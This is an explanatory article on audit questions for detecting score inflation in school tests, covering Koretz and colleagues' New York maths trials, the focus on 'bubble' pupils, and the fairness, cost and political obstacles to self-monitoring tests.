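The audit questions were harder than the familiar ones but equally hard in both years, so their difficulty alone does not explain the smaller gain. Equal learning can still produce somewhat different gains on easy and hard questions. One common model assumes that learning multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor on every question. The odds on familiar questions rose from 60:40 to 72:28, a factor of about 1.7. The same factor would have raised the audit score from 50% to about 63%. It reached only 54%, so most of the gain on familiar questions did not carry over to the audit questions.

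The kind of audit question determines how much of the 12-point gain is misleading. If the audit questions cover the same topics in unfamiliar ways, coaching is a likely explanation and 4 points is the better estimate of what pupils learned. If they cover topics that the test usually leaves out, the 12-point gain on the usual topics may be real. If the usual topics make up 60% of the subject, the overall gain would then be 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 4 = 8.8 points.

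The comparison requires audit questions in the first year, before anyone knows which patterns teachers will exploit. If the organisers add them later, they can target known patterns but have no first-year audit score for comparison. They would have only the 72% and 54% scores, and harder questions could explain the entire difference.

The test's ordinary scoring cannot show how difficult the questions were before pupils prepared for them. Testing agencies repeat some questions each year to put the results on a common scale. If preparation has made those questions easier, the calculation counts the improvement as greater ability, and the new scale includes the inflation. One solution is to measure the difficulty of both kinds of question in another state or district, where pupils have not prepared for the test.

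### Three trials in New York

Koretz, Jennings and colleagues tried audit questions in New York's maths tests for three grades. In the first trial, small random samples of pupils answered six audit questions in a field test, which the state used to try out new material. The second trial included up to four audit questions in each version of the real test. The third used the state's own questions on parts of the curriculum it had not tested before.

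The researchers had no results from before the inflation began, so they compared the gap between familiar and audit questions across groups of pupils. They focused mainly on "bubble" pupils, who had scored just below the pass mark the year before. Schools had a strong reason to drill these pupils, since a small gain would turn a fail into a pass. If the audit questions detected inflation, these pupils should have had a larger gap than others.

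They did in many of the comparisons, and the gap was also related to poverty in the school. The result for bubble pupils is the stronger evidence because it follows directly from the schools' incentives, whereas poorer schools may differ in what they teach for reasons unrelated to the test. A number of comparisons found nothing, but these results are hard to interpret because four or six questions are very few and some may have been too similar to the familiar ones. Koretz and colleagues conclude that audit questions can detect inflation, but that researchers still need to learn which kinds work best.

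### Fairness, cost and incentives

Audit questions can seem unfair because they may ask about things that pupils have not learned. Under professional standards quoted by Ho and Polikoff, pupils should have a chance to learn whatever a promotion or graduation test covers. The second New York trial largely avoided this problem by placing the audit questions among questions the state was trying out, which did not count towards pupils' scores. Some audit questions in the trials went beyond New York's own standards. The researchers expected these to be more controversial and identified the results that included them.

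Inflation can also be unfair. One study found that the gap between racial groups in New York's maths scores had narrowed because Black and Hispanic pupils improved on the parts of the curriculum that the test covered predictably. If they did not also improve in the rest of maths, the scores overstated how much the schools had helped them.

Trying out audit questions elsewhere to measure their difficulty costs money and takes up time in schools that gain little from helping. Making the whole test unpredictable would make separate audit questions unnecessary, but Koretz and Béguin think it impractical. Test makers would have to write far more new material, and results would be harder to compare between years.

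Self-monitoring tests also face a political obstacle, because everyone in the system benefits from rising scores and audit questions can only leave a gain unchanged or make it look smaller. Koretz and Béguin therefore think that these tests would need either a change in policy or an independent organisation with no stake in the results. In a 2020 article quoted by Nonpartisan Education Review, Koretz wrote that this and similar proposals had led to little further research and not changed practice.
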